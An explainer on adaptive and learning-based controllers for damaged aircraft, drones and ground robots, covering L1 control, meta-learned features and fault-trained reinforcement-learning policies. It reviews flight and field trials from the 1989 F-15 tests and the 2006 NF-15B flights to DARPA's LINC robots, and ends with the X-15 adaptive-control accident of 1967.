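Raising γ makes a model reference controller react faster to damage, but it also turns rapid swings in the gains into rapid commands to the actuators. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan, 2021) states that conventional model reference controllers lose their robustness guarantees when adaptation is fast, so they work only for conditions that change slowly. L1 adaptive control, named after a mathematical measure in its stability condition, lets the estimate change quickly and puts a filter between it and the actuators.

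In the example, the software keeps the healthy model and adds one unknown, σ, to cover everything the model leaves out:

x′ = x + u + σ

After the damage, σ is really −0.5u, but the software doesn't need to know that. It runs a state predictor, a copy of the model that includes the current estimate of σ, and revises the estimate whenever predicted and measured motion disagree. It then subtracts the estimate from its normal order. If the estimate were perfect and the correction immediate, the order would be

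u = −3x + 2r + 0.5u

which rearranges to u = −6x + 4r. The controller arrives at the gains that the damaged vehicle needs without ever estimating a gain.

The correction isn't immediate because it first passes through a low-pass filter, which lets only slow changes through. If the filter responds at a rate of 10 per second, the correction builds up at a rate of 5 per second, because the damaged actuator carries out only half of each command. The correction is 86% complete after 0.4 seconds. Choosing the filter is the central design decision because a slower filter leaves the damage uncorrected for longer, while a faster one lets more noise through to the actuators and makes the vehicle less tolerant of delays.

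The guarantee is stronger than the previous method's because it covers the period just after the change as well as the long run. Snyder and colleagues prove that the vehicle stays within a calculable distance of an ideal system whose controller has the exact value of every unknown. Faster estimation shortens that distance. But the ideal system has the same filter, so a damaged vehicle could stay close to it and still respond too slowly to remain in its recoverable set.

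The proof also requires that the unknowns have known bounds and that each control input keeps acting mainly in its own direction. It does not cover a control that is reversed or completely dead.

Snyder and colleagues developed their version for Learn-to-Fly, a NASA project in which an aircraft builds its own aerodynamic model during flight. The Lyapunov quantity can jump each time the software replaces its model, so the proof requires a minimum time between replacements. If each jump can multiply the quantity by up to four, and the quantity decays at a rate of 1 per second between jumps, the software has to wait more than 1.4 seconds before replacing the model again.

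To learn the model, the project added small oscillations to the control-surface commands, because steady commands lack the excitation needed. This conflicted with the controller's job of suppressing disturbances. In simulation, when the controller suppressed too much of the disturbance, the modelling software had trouble identifying the aircraft's dynamics. An adaptive controller that keeps the motion very smooth can therefore leave the diagnostic software with little motion to analyse.

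Engineers can also use the filtered correction to diagnose damage. *From Propeller Damage Estimation and Adaptation to Fault Tolerant Control* (2023) uses the L1 corrections to estimate how much thrust each propeller of a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, still produces. When the estimated damage to one propeller reaches 50%, the drone switches to a separate control law for serious faults. Its propellers can lift 2.5 times its weight, so in a level hover each one works at 40% of its maximum thrust. A propeller could therefore lose up to 60% of its maximum thrust and still carry its share of the weight, which leaves a modest margin at the point of switching.

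### Features learned beforehand, with a few weights adjusted in use

An L1 controller makes no use of the fact that damage and terrain tend to change a vehicle in familiar ways. The next method learns those ways from data beforehand and leaves only a few numbers to find during operation. In the example, engineers might know that damage almost always changes b and nothing else. The software then has to estimate one number, and its control law is

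u = (−3x + 2r) / b̂

where b̂ is the current estimate of b. When b̂ reaches 0.5, the gains are −6 and 4. Even a steady command is enough to find b̂, as long as the order isn't zero, because there is no second unknown to confuse it with. The price is that if the damage changes something else, such as how fast deviations grow on their own, no value of b̂ is right.

For a real vehicle, a neural network supplies the likely patterns of change, called features, and the weights measure how much of each pattern is present. Lupu and colleagues trained the GVR-Bot's network with meta-learning, which trains a model to be easy to adapt later. They cut their driving data into random stretches lasting 1.2 to 30 seconds. For each stretch, the program calculated the four correction factors that fitted best, then adjusted the network to make predictions with those factors more accurate. This training favored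 features that four numbers could adjust to any stretch of ground, so the network didn't have to predict every surface by itself.

Their proof has the same Lyapunov form as before but shows only that the errors shrink quickly to within a fixed range and stay there. The range is wider if the features fit the terrain badly, the sensors are noisy, or the true factors keep changing. The forgetting term also widens it by continually pulling the factors away from their best values. The usefulness of the guarantee therefore depends on how good the features are, and no proof establishes that 20 minutes of driving produced good ones.

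Almost all of the computing load comes from processing camera images. Updating four numbers takes very little computation, but the image network has 21 million parameters (numbers set during training). Lupu and colleagues chose the smallest available version of the network so that an onboard graphics processor could keep up.

Research in 2025 and 2026 has concentrated on which of the network's parameters to update during operation. Updating the whole network takes too much computing time and can erase what it learned before (catastrophic forgetting). The usual compromise is to update only the last layer, whose weights enter the equations linearly. *Meta-Learning Online Dynamics Model Adaptation in Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025) reduces the number of updated parameters further, for speed. Its network stores several sets of last-layer weights, and while the vehicle is moving, the software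 changes little more than the proportions in which it mixes them.

Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh (2025), in *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks*, question whether the last layer is the right one to change. They first simulate actuator faults. Because they know each simulated fault exactly, they can calculate the ideal correction and train a network to copy it. They then test the network on faults it was not trained on, making small random changes to one layer at a time and measuring the effect on tracking error. In use, the controller adapts the layer whose changes reduced the average error most.

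The proof covers actuators that have lost some, but not all, of their effectiveness. It assumes that an ideal set of weights exists for the chosen layer. The guaranteed error becomes smaller if a separate program can estimate the fault, which is a reason to combine this method with fault detection.

*Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) takes a third approach, adjusting about 1% of a network's parameters through a compact mathematical shortcut. The controller uses the adjusted network to predict the results of possible commands before choosing one. The paper includes flights of a real quadrotor with 35% extra payload. Nobody seems to have compared all these choices on the same damaged vehicle, so buyers can't yet assume that one way of selecting the adjustable parameters is best.

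### Policies trained on many simulated faults

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a score, and gradually changes its behaviour to score higher. The resulting control law is called a policy. To prepare the policy for damage, engineers introduce random faults during training, then freeze it before it goes into the vehicle.

A frozen policy that reacts only to the current state and command has to compromise between healthy and damaged vehicles. In the example, gains of −4 and 2.4 keep the vehicle stable whether b is 1 (healthy) or 0.5 (damaged), but the healthy vehicle settles 20% below its command and the damaged one 20% above it. *MAVEN* (2026) describes the same weakness in a quadrotor policy trained on thrust losses of up to 50%. The policy's behaviour was a kind of average over its training conditions, and it failed when the fault was too extreme.

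Training a controller on faults can make it perform worse under some of them. In *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026), four-fifths of the training runs with simulated walking machines included a fault. The resulting policy did better on average than one trained without faults, but it did worse under some faults.

A policy with a memory can avoid the compromise. In the example, b equals (x′ − x)/u, so the policy can work out which vehicle it is controlling from a short record of past motion and orders. *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built with funding from South Korea's Agency for Defense Development. In the first phase of training, one network received the drone's physical parameters from the simulator and compressed them into a short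 code, while a policy learned to fly using that code. A real drone can't measure all those parameters, so in the second phase another network learned to reproduce the code from one second of motion and orders.

The learned weights of both the policy and the second network are fixed in use, but the drone's behaviour still adapts because the code keeps changing. Every copy of the software therefore stays identical and retains nothing from more than a second ago. Kim and colleagues also kept a conventional controller in place and limited the policy's contribution to 20% of that controller's command.

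In Kim and colleagues' simulations of a hovering drone with one weakened motor, this controller succeeded in 95% of runs, compared with 53% for the conventional controller alone. A run counted as a success if the drone held position to within about 17 centimetres for at least one second, which is an easy standard for a vehicle that has to fly home. They simulated thrust losses of at most 36% in that motor and did not test complete failures. MAVEN's learned policies handled more severe damage in simulation, completing more than 70% of trials after a 60% loss of thrust.

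A controller can use sensors to measure the fault instead of inferring it. Marquis and Farhood (2026), in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that sensors report which of three control surfaces is stuck and at what angle. They trained policies on surfaces stuck at up to half of their travel, because beyond that too little control authority might remain to cope with wind. They compared a simpler policy, which received the fault report as extra inputs, with a design in which a second network used the report to change the policy's internal settings.

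Both designs coped with stuck surfaces. Marquis and Farhood then tested them on a fault that neither had been trained on, a rudder that fluttered for up to ten seconds. In the worst simulated case, the simpler policy strayed 160 metres from its path, while the best versions of the two-network design stayed within 30 metres. However, the two-network design wasn't dependable at every value of the setting that controls how much the second network can alter the first. At values of 32 and 64, the average peak error with a fluttering rudder was about 20 metres, but at 48 it exceeded 150 metres. A good result from one version of a learned controller can therefore be a very poor guide to how a similar version will perform.

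No proof rules out surprises of this kind. Reinforcement learning provides statistics from the simulator, which depend on how well the simulator matches the vehicle and which faults the engineers included. For example, Kim and colleagues excluded the faults that leave the least control authority, as did Marquis and Farhood.

Almost all the computation such policies require is for training, and running them takes little. The largest that Marquis and Farhood report needs about 57,000 arithmetic operations per decision and makes 25 decisions a second, which uses about 0.14% of the computing capacity of a hobbyist's small computer.

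### Matching the method to the vehicle

The methods are easy to combine, and many of the systems above already use more than one. For example, in *Neural L1 Adaptive Control of Vehicle Lateral Dynamics*, Mukherjee, Gonultas and colleagues (2024) add a neural network's estimate to that of an L1 controller for steering a model car. The network's last layer adapts continuously, and its inner layers adapt in batches.

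For a large drone with spare control surfaces and a well-tested model, detection and reallocation is a sensible starting point, since engineers can list the likely faults and the normal control law runs until one appears. A small tracked robot crossing unfamiliar ground faces changes too frequent and varied to list, so continuous adaptation with learned features suits it better. A quadrotor can tumble in well under a second after losing thrust, which favours L1 control or a policy already trained on the fault. In each case the buyer should find out how long the vehicle has before it leaves its recoverable set, and rule out any method that takes longer to respond.

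| Method | What it needs beforehand | Speed | Guarantee | Computing load in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and reconfigure | A model of the healthy vehicle, a list of faults, and fault-free recordings to set the threshold | Often a second or more, mostly for detection | Good compensation if the diagnosis is right and enough control authority remains | Low, rising with the number of observers |
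| Model reference adaptive control | The form of the model and the direction in which each control acts | Depends on the adaptation rate, which can't safely be very high | Tracking error shrinks to zero under strict assumptions, though the gains may stay wrong | Very low |
| L1 adaptive control | A nominal model and bounds on the unknowns | Estimates every cycle, corrects at the speed of the filter | Stays within a calculable distance of an ideal system with the same filter | Low, but needs a fast cycle |
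| Learned features, few weights | Recordings of the vehicle (20 minutes for the GVR-Bot) or simulated faults | Adjusts every cycle | Error shrinks to a fixed range, whose width depends on the features | Low for the weights, high if a camera network supplies the features |
| Frozen reinforcement-learned policy | An accurate simulator and a wide range of simulated faults | About one second if it infers the fault, less if sensors report it | No proof, only success rates on the faults tested | Low, after heavy training |

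## What trials on aircraft and ground vehicles found

Between 1989 and 2023, US government programmes tried most of these methods on real aircraft and robots. In nearly every trial, engineers chose the fault in advance and imposed it through software, so they could remove it if something went wrong. They usually measured how well the vehicle followed commands, or how hard a pilot had to work to fly it. Several controllers made moderate faults easier to handle. One also made an aircraft harder to fly in some tests, partly because of a setting its designers added as a precaution.

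### The F-15 flights of 1989 and 1990

The F-15 flown by the Air Force and NASA used the most direct method, which was to diagnose the damage and then reallocate control. Tomayko describes the system's three parts: a detector for unexpected accelerations, an estimator that calculated how much effect the damaged control surface still had, and a mixer that divided the pilot's commands among the surfaces.

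Three NASA pilots made 25 flights between December 1989 and April 1990, at medium altitudes and below the speed of sound. The software could lock a control surface at a chosen angle, or make the right stabilator (a tail surface that moves as a whole) behave as if 50%, 80% or all of it were missing. A fighter uses its two stabilators to control both pitch and roll. The pilots compared how the aircraft flew when healthy, when impaired, and when impaired but reconfigured by the software.

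The main weakness was in detecting failed surfaces. Tomayko reports that the detector sensed only 61% of the failures, and only 25% on one flight in February. He also reports that it was right every time it sensed a failure, but that claim calls for some caution because he describes an incorrect detection on the second flight. Engineers traced that error to wrong weight figures in the onboard computer and corrected them a few flights later. A detector that compares the aircraft with a model depends on accurate weight figures, and a military aircraft's weight changes whenever it burns fuel or releases a weapon.

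The mixer did better. It handled a surface locked at two or four degrees but worked poorly at six. The software was so large that the computer could update its corrections only 20 times a second, while engineers preferred 80 for precise flying. The delay made the nose bob up and down when pilots tried to hold a gunsight on another aircraft. The GVR-Bot's controller also runs at 20 cycles a second, which is fast enough for a robot that drives at walking pace.

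Test pilots grade an aircraft on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 for excellent to 10 for uncontrollable. Ratings below 4 are Level 1, meaning the aircraft is satisfactory as it is, and a rating of 7 is Level 3, meaning it has major deficiencies. On average, the pilots gave the healthy F-15 a 2, the impaired aircraft between 4 and 7, and the reconfigured aircraft between 4 and 5. The software therefore helped most with the worst faults, did little for the mild ones, and never restored the healthy aircraft's rating. On some flights engineers bypassed the detector and estimator to test the mixer alone, so a good rating for the reconfigured aircraft does not necessarily mean that the software found the fault by itself.

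The software disengaged whenever the pilots rolled the aircraft faster than 200 degrees a second, because its designers assumed that nobody would roll a damaged fighter that hard. The pilots complained that the limit was too low, which Tomayko takes as a sign that they had come to trust the software. But they knew that the damage was simulated and that the normal flight controls would take over if the software disengaged. A pilot whose aircraft was really damaged would probably be more careful.

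After the programme, Boeing tried to extend the method to a missing wing like the Israeli F-15's. The software could not restore control in a simulation that used wind-tunnel data for a partly missing right wing. The method corrected for changes in the effect of the control surfaces, which correspond to changes in b, the actuator's effectiveness, in the earlier example of the drifting vehicle. A missing wing also changes how the aircraft moves without any control input, and the calculation did not cover those more complex changes.

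The same flights produced two by-products that worked better than the self-repairing control. One was a program that diagnosed faults for the maintenance crews. Up to half of the faults that fighter pilots reported could not be reproduced on the ground. *Flight demonstration of a self repairing flight control system* explains that some faults appear only under the loads of hard manoeuvring or when the hydraulics are working at their limit. The other by-product was steering with the engines alone, which NASA pilots first explored in spare minutes at the end of flights. NASA later landed an F-15 this way, and in 1995 an MD-11 airliner. The Air Force had hoped to put self-repairing control into its next fighter, but that aircraft used only some of the principles.

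### The neural network flights of 2006

NASA's next major flight trial used the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 with an extra pair of small wings, called canards, ahead of the main ones. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes the flights. The aircraft's software compared its response with a reference model, much as model reference adaptive control does, and three small neural networks adjusted their weights until the error shrank, without a diagnosis step.

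Engineers tested two kinds of fault. They altered the feedback that moved the canards, which made the aircraft less stable in pitch, and they froze the left stabilator, either at the position it needed for steady flight or two or four degrees away from it. With one stabilator frozen, a pitch command produced half the usual pitching effect and also rolled the aircraft. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) report in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that pulling the stick back with this fault produced more roll than pitch.

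Two test pilots flew the aircraft with each fault, with the networks off and on, at one altitude and one speed. In one task they held formation beside an F-18, and in the other they kept a gunsight on an F-18 in a 3g turn. The project's target was an improvement of one full level on the rating scale. Both pilots had rated the healthy aircraft 2. These are the ratings for holding a precise position in formation with the left stabilator frozen.

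| Stabilator frozen at | Pilot A, networks off | Pilot A, networks on | Pilot B, networks off | Pilot B, networks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady-flight position | 5 on the first attempt, 3 on the second | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Pilot A flew the same fault twice without the networks and rated the aircraft differently each time, which makes the rest of the table harder to interpret. On the first flight he struggled with the aircraft and rated it 5. A failure in one of the real control channels then ended the mission before he could try the fault with the networks on. On a later flight with the same fault, again without the networks, he rated the aircraft 3. The networks improved the aircraft by a full level compared with the first rating but made no difference compared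 with the second.

The pilot had learned to fly the aircraft, which had not changed between the two flights. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that during the formation task he was unconsciously pushing the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll. Bomben and colleagues recommended bringing in guest pilots who had not practised on milder faults, since only they could give a true first impression. A remote operator who cannot feel the motion may take longer to find the diagonal input, and a fixed guidance program will never find it. Adaptation might therefore help more on unmanned vehicles than it did with two experienced test pilots aboard.

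### Why adaptation made the rolling worse

In formation flight, pilot B gave the roll axis a 7 for two of the three frozen positions with the networks on. He had run into pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response fall out of step, so each correction adds to the swing it was meant to stop. Pilot A had no such problem in roll. The difference was in what the networks had learned. The frozen position can't explain it, because once the aircraft had settled, it responded to small movements in almost the same way for all three positions.

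To find out why, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes took the weights recorded at the end of each flight, held them constant in a computer model, and then varied them one at a time. Most of the trouble came from a single weight that fed roll commands into the pitch channel. This weight reduced the unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled, but in pilot B's two bad cases it had grown large enough to distort the roll response.

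Another weight, in the roll network, could have offset the distortion, as it did in pilot B's third case, but in the two bad cases it hardly changed. The designers had given each network's learning input a dead zone, a range of small errors that do not trigger learning, so that the network would not keep adapting to trivial disturbances. They set its width at 120% of the errors seen during moderately aggressive manoeuvres in the simulator. Formation flying mostly involves pitch, and the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even while the aircraft was oscillating, so the roll network had no error to learn from. When Bosworth and Williams-Hayes raised the roll weight to its limit in their model, the normal roll response returned.

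A narrower dead zone would have let the network respond, but also made it more sensitive to ordinary small errors. The designers had to choose the width before they knew which combination of fault, pilot and task would occur, so it's hard to call their choice a simple mistake.

The networks did help in other cases. With the stabilator frozen two degrees away, pilot A found the aircraft less sluggish and noticed less unwanted roll. The flight data support both impressions. The frequency at which the aircraft naturally responded in pitch rose from about 2.1 to nearly 3 radians a second, and around that frequency the unwanted roll fell by 30%. The improvement could take time. On another flight, pilot A felt the aircraft improve after about 30 seconds of formation flying, by which time the networks' weights had shifted. An unmanned vehicle with one second to recover would gain little from learning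 this slow, although the rest of the controller acts immediately.

The gunsight task gave similarly mixed results. Pilot A found it easier to bring the sight onto the target with the networks on, for every frozen position he tried. For pilot B, the networks made the two-degree fault clearly worse, and his rating for holding the sight steady in pitch went from 2.5 to 6. The oscillation was mainly in pitch, whereas in formation it had been in roll. The engineers also tried training the networks with a few deliberate stick movements before the task, to supply the varied commands that learning needs. Pilot A reported that this helped with the four-degree fault but made the two-degree fault worse.

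The canard fault was milder in flight than the simulator had predicted, so there was little for the networks to improve. They still seemed to help, and pilot A's tendency to oscillate in formation disappeared when they were on. Engineers who knew the aircraft very well had misjudged how serious the fault would be, which is a reason for caution about controllers tested only in a simulator.

The networks also did not harm the aircraft's handling when there was no fault, and real sensor noise did not disturb their learning. Both findings favour the software and are evidence about c, the number of losses that the software itself would cause. But they come from a short series of flights by alert test pilots and cannot rule out a rare failure.

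Bomben and colleagues report that the result took a lot of work. An early version of the controller reacted so strongly to errors that it coped well with simulated faults almost without the networks, but it risked shaking the airframe. When engineers weakened its reactions to avoid this, the controller relied much more on the networks. The original yaw control also added to the unwanted coupling between axes, so engineers replaced it with a conventional design. They often fine-tuned the system with a pilot in the simulator instead of calculating the settings. Bomben and colleagues conclude that so much tuning contradicts the promise of a system that can deal with unforeseen failures.

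Safety rules also limited the tests. The team excluded frozen angles beyond four degrees because the normal flight controls would take over at once if the research software disconnected, and a larger angle would have made that handover violent. Because the software used the control surfaces in unusual combinations, the team planned manoeuvres to keep predicted loads within 70% of what the structure was designed to bear. Loads on the ailerons still reached 84% a few times. A controller could save an aircraft from a frozen tail surface but overload another part, and the onboard computer had too little memory to run a program to check for this.

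### Aircraft without a pilot aboard

Remotely piloted aircraft allow harsher tests. In December 1998, the Air Force Research Laboratory and Boeing made two flights with adaptive software called RESTORE on the X-36, a remotely piloted research jet with no tail, and simulated failures of its control surfaces. The test was demanding because an aircraft without a tail has fewer surfaces that can compensate for a failed one, but two flights can show only that the software can work.

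In a 2008 test funded by DARPA, Rockwell Collins released about 60% of one wing from a small unmanned model of the F/A-18 fighter in flight. The controller kept the model in the air and landed it. This damage was much closer to the Israeli F-15's than anything NASA could attempt with crewed aircraft. But engineers chose beforehand which piece would come off, and the break was clean, whereas enemy fire may also cut wiring, start a leak, or leave a bent surface dragging in the air. A small model also differs from a full-size drone in weight, speed and stiffness, so success with the model does not carry over directly to the drone.

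NASA's Learn-to-Fly flights dealt with a related problem, controlling an aircraft whose aerodynamics nobody had measured in detail. Snyder and colleagues describe tests of a fixed-wing unmanned aircraft at Langley Research Center. The L1 controller had to keep the aircraft stable from the start, when the software's model of it could be little more than a guess.

A safety pilot on the ground took off by radio control, flew the aircraft through various conditions, including stalls, and then switched on the autonomous mode, in which it flew back and forth between two points. The pilot also landed it. Whenever the pilot was flying, the commands went straight to the control surfaces and the control law was off. Snyder and colleagues conclude that the flights validated their combination of control and learning. Controlling an aircraft with unknown aerodynamics is much like controlling one whose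 aerodynamics have just changed, so the result is relevant to damaged aircraft. But after sudden damage the software would have no quiet period in which to learn, and the controller never flew the aircraft near the ground, where there is the least room to recover.

### The robots at Sandia

DARPA's Learning Introspective Control (LINC) programme aimed to handle changes that a vehicle's designers had not predicted. "Introspective" means that the software monitors the vehicle's own behaviour. Throughout 2023, research teams tested their software at the Robotic Vehicle Range of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, using Army robots as stand-ins for larger vehicles. The finished controller was about the size of a mobile phone.

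DARPA reported in 2024 that the algorithms worked as intended, and described one unplanned example. After high winds damaged a robot's tracks, the robot turned its body so that the wind pushed it up a slope. If the account is right, this is a rare case of a controller coping with real damage. But it is only an anecdote, because DARPA doesn't say how often the robot managed this or how an ordinary controller would have done in the same wind.

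The best published figures come from Lupu and colleagues, whose GVR-Bot drove a circuit with four exercises:

- **Chicane.** The robot wound through a walled track with about 25 centimetres to spare on each side, while the organisers weakened its tracks without warning the controller.
- **Carpet ramp.** It crossed a slippery wooden slope with patches of carpet, again with weakened tracks, so that one track could grip while the other slid.
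- **Narrowing corridor.** It drove between walls that closed in, with weakened tracks.
- **Wedges.** It climbed over separate wooden wedges, on which it lost grip and could tip over. Nobody weakened its tracks here.

A person used a joystick to drive the robot through each exercise four times. Lupu and colleagues measured how far the robot's forward speed and turning rate were from their intended values. In the chicane, the error was 42% smaller for forward speed and 19% smaller for turning rate with the software on. The carpet ramp had the largest overall reduction, at 62% for forward speed and 46% for turning rate. In the other two exercises, the reductions were between 33% and 64%.

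The slope of the ramp changed how the robot handled. The GVR-Bot carries its weight high, so when it tilts sideways, most of the weight moves onto one track and the other loses its grip. Without the software, the robot hardly responded when the driver pushed the joystick to turn. With it, the controller raised its correction for turning sharply, and the robot followed gentler turns that were less likely to tip it over.

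These percentages do not isolate what the adaptive controller contributed. With the software off, Lupu and colleagues compared the robot's motion with the joystick command. With it on, they compared the motion with a path from the planning program, which had already turned the driver's command into something the robot could safely do. The robot would follow that path more closely than the joystick command simply because the path was easier to follow.

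The comparison is also harder to interpret because the robot drove more slowly with the software on. Its average speed in the chicane was about 40% of its speed without the software. If a weak track delivers a fixed fraction of the commanded speed, the error it causes is roughly proportional to speed. Slowing down would then by itself have cut the error by about 60%, more than the 42% that Lupu and colleagues measured. The four exercises took a total of 147 seconds with the software on and 89 seconds without it. Slowing down on a damaged track is sensible, but a conventional controller with a lower speed limit could do that too.

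### How much the adaptation contributed

The indoor figures of eight allow a cleaner comparison, because every controller followed the same path with the same weakened track. The full adaptive controller cut the average error by 3.2 centimetres, and a version without the camera network cut it by 2.3, so the four adapting factors produced more than two-thirds of the improvement. The network accounted for the rest, which is somewhat surprising because the engineers hadn't retrained it for the indoor floor.

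Outdoors, Lupu and colleagues drove the robot in a straight line across two slopes, one of flat stones and one of loose gravel, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. They ran each of two adaptive controllers five times, alternating between them and raking the gravel flat after each run. The robot strayed 53% less from its path with the controller that used the camera network. The two controllers performed about equally on the stones and differed once the robot reached the gravel and began to slip. Because both controllers were adapting, the 53% measures only the benefit of recognising the ground, not the benefit of adapting.

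In Lupu and colleagues' simulation, the same camera network cut the error by about 90%. The simulation used different ground and a different measure of error from the outdoor trial, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a buyer who sees a 90% improvement in a simulator should expect a much smaller one outdoors.

Riviere, Lathrop and Chung (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Spectral Expansion for Planning with Dynamical Systems*, tested the planning program on a similar circuit and counted accidents, a measure closer to what a military buyer wants to know. Ten times a second, the planner searched possible movements over the next 1.6 seconds and changed the driver's command if it predicted a collision. At one narrow point, where the robot had less than five centimetres to spare, the planner slowed it from 1 metre a second to 0.25 and steered it clear of the walls without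 a new command from the driver.

The same professional driver drove the robot with and without the planner. Without it, the robot hit something or tipped over six times: three times in the narrowing corridor, twice in the chicane and once on a ramp. With the planner, it had no accidents. The researchers had asked the driver to try to cause accidents, so six is not a normal driver's accident rate. Each count comes from a single run that Riviere and colleagues selected. If accidents happen independently, a run with none is statistically consistent with a true average of up to three per run.

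The figure of zero also excludes one collision, which happened after someone mistakenly switched the software off for a few seconds. Excluding it is fair for judging the planner, but a military unit would use the planner and the switch together and would have to count such collisions as losses.

The assisted robot had the planner, the adaptive controller and a map of hazards made from its camera images, while the unassisted robot had none of these. Finding out how much the adaptive controller contributed to the result would require an experiment that switched off one part at a time.

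### After 2023

DARPA planned to continue LINC in 2024 with larger vehicles and boats, and the company Aurora has since compared different operator modes in a boat trial. The move to larger vehicles and boats is an important step because slowing down, which helped the GVR-Bot a great deal, will take longer to work on them and will help less. A nine-kilogram robot can stop almost at once when its planner predicts trouble, but a truck at speed needs many metres to stop and a boat drifts even with its engine off.

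Academic work in 2025 and 2026 has produced more capable controllers but little evidence from damaged vehicles. The results for weakened motors and stuck control surfaces described earlier come from simulations, and the real quadrotor that flew with extra payload was undamaged. The Air Force has flown learned controllers in mock air combat on the X-62A, a modified F-16, but these flights tested how an undamaged aircraft manoeuvres.

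### From better handling to saved vehicles

None of these trials compared the survival rates of damaged vehicles with and without the software. Handling ratings and tracking errors are only loosely related to survival. An F-15 whose handling rating improves from 7 to 5 is easier to fly, but NASA's pilots had also kept it in the air at 7.

The trials do put some limits on s, the share of repairable faults from which the software actually saves the vehicle. A system that must detect a fault before it responds cannot save more vehicles than it detects, so the F-15's detector would have capped s at 61%, even if everything after it had worked perfectly. For the invented fleet used earlier, the most that such a system could prevent is

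5 × 0.30 × 0.61 = 0.92

losses per 100,000 hours. Even that is probably too high, because NASA had good reason to leave out any fault that might have killed a pilot.

The 2006 flights also tested very few different faults, with three positions of one frozen surface and several settings of one canard fault. If the true value of s is around 70%, measuring it to within ten percentage points takes about 80 independent faults, chosen to resemble those in the accident records. More flights with the same fault would show whether the software behaves consistently, which is well worth checking given pilot B's experience, but they would not increase the number of different faults tested.

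The flights provide almost no information about c, the losses that the software causes. The longest of the 25 F-15 flights lasted 2.8 hours, so together they came to 70 hours at most. No aircraft was lost, but over so few hours the true rate could still be as high as about 4,300 losses per 100,000 hours, compared with the invented fleet's break-even rate of 1.05. The pilots were also ready to switch the system off at any moment, and an operator watching several vehicles at once may not be able to do the same.

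Small drones allow better experiments. A test team can jam or cut off real parts on dozens of them, let the learning controller fly each one without intervening until it lands or crashes, and repeat the tests on an equal number with ordinary autopilots. Rockwell Collins had already removed most of a wing from a model F/A-18 with no one aboard.

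## How adaptive controllers fail and how it shows

Engineers may tune a conventional control law badly, but its gains stay where they set them. An adaptive controller has a second feedback loop that changes the gains of the first, and the second loop can go wrong even when every part of the vehicle works. Such failures contribute to c, the losses that the software itself causes. They are too rare for a short series of trials to reveal reliably, so engineers have learned about them largely from mathematics, simulators and one fatal accident. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace flight accident, as of 2014, that killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

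### The X-15 accident of 1967

A B-52 bomber carried the X-15 rocket plane to 45,000 feet and released it. The X-15 climbed so high that its control surfaces had almost no air to push against, so it also had small rockets for turning. Two of the three X-15s had fixed-gain systems to damp unwanted swings, and the third had an adaptive system, Honeywell's MH-96.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the MH-96 compared the aircraft's rate of pitch or roll with a simple reference model and multiplied the difference by a gain. A high gain keeps the aircraft close to the model, but too high a gain makes the control surfaces oscillate. The MH-96 therefore raised its gain until a small oscillation appeared, a sign that the system was on the verge of instability, and then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. It did not need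 airspeed readings or accurate data on the aircraft's aerodynamics.

Pilots liked the adaptive controller, especially outside the atmosphere and during re-entry, when it damped the aircraft's swings earlier than the fixed-gain system did. But it set its gain from a single measurement, the size of that oscillation. Electrical noise, turbulence and the pilot's stick movements could disturb this measurement and drive the gain too low. When the aircraft hardly moved, slack in the mechanical linkage hid the oscillation, and the gain drifted too high.

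On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams flew this aircraft to about 260,000 feet. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, describes the sequence of events. One minute after release, the motor of an experiment on the right wingtip began to arc, sending electrical noise through the aircraft for almost three minutes. Management had not required environmental tests for experimental equipment that it did not consider critical to flight. Adams reported warning lights for his computer and instruments, and a minute later the loss of the pitch and roll dampers. Meanwhile, as he rocked the wings for an experiment, the nose began to drift slowly to the right.

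Adams had switched his main attitude indicator to a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally. His later control movements suggest that he read it as if it were still in the normal mode. He took manual control of the small rockets with a separate stick but didn't correct the yaw. He was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he changed sticks, but he apparently forgot. The control room had erratic data and several reports of trouble, yet the flight controller kept telling him he was in good shape. At 10:34:01, just under four minutes after release, Adams radioed that he was in a spin.

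After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted 45-degree dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed of 26 degrees a second. Seventeen seconds after that, the aircraft began to break up, and Adams was killed.

NASA attributes the oscillation to saturation, which occurs when a component reaches its limit. Large, slow signals saturated the electronics and hid the small, rapid oscillation that the system used to set its gain. The gain therefore rose when it should have fallen, and the control surfaces began to oscillate. Once the surfaces reached their maximum speed, the oscillation sustained itself. The X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so saturation in one axis also took away control of the other.

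The original accident board judged that Adams had confused the roll and yaw indications, possibly because of distraction or vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected him during the climb or the experiments. They put more weight on the electrical noise, the display and the control room, and think the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground controllers had aborted it when the warnings appeared. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) likewise conclude that failures of power, control and instruments shaped the pilot's decisions.

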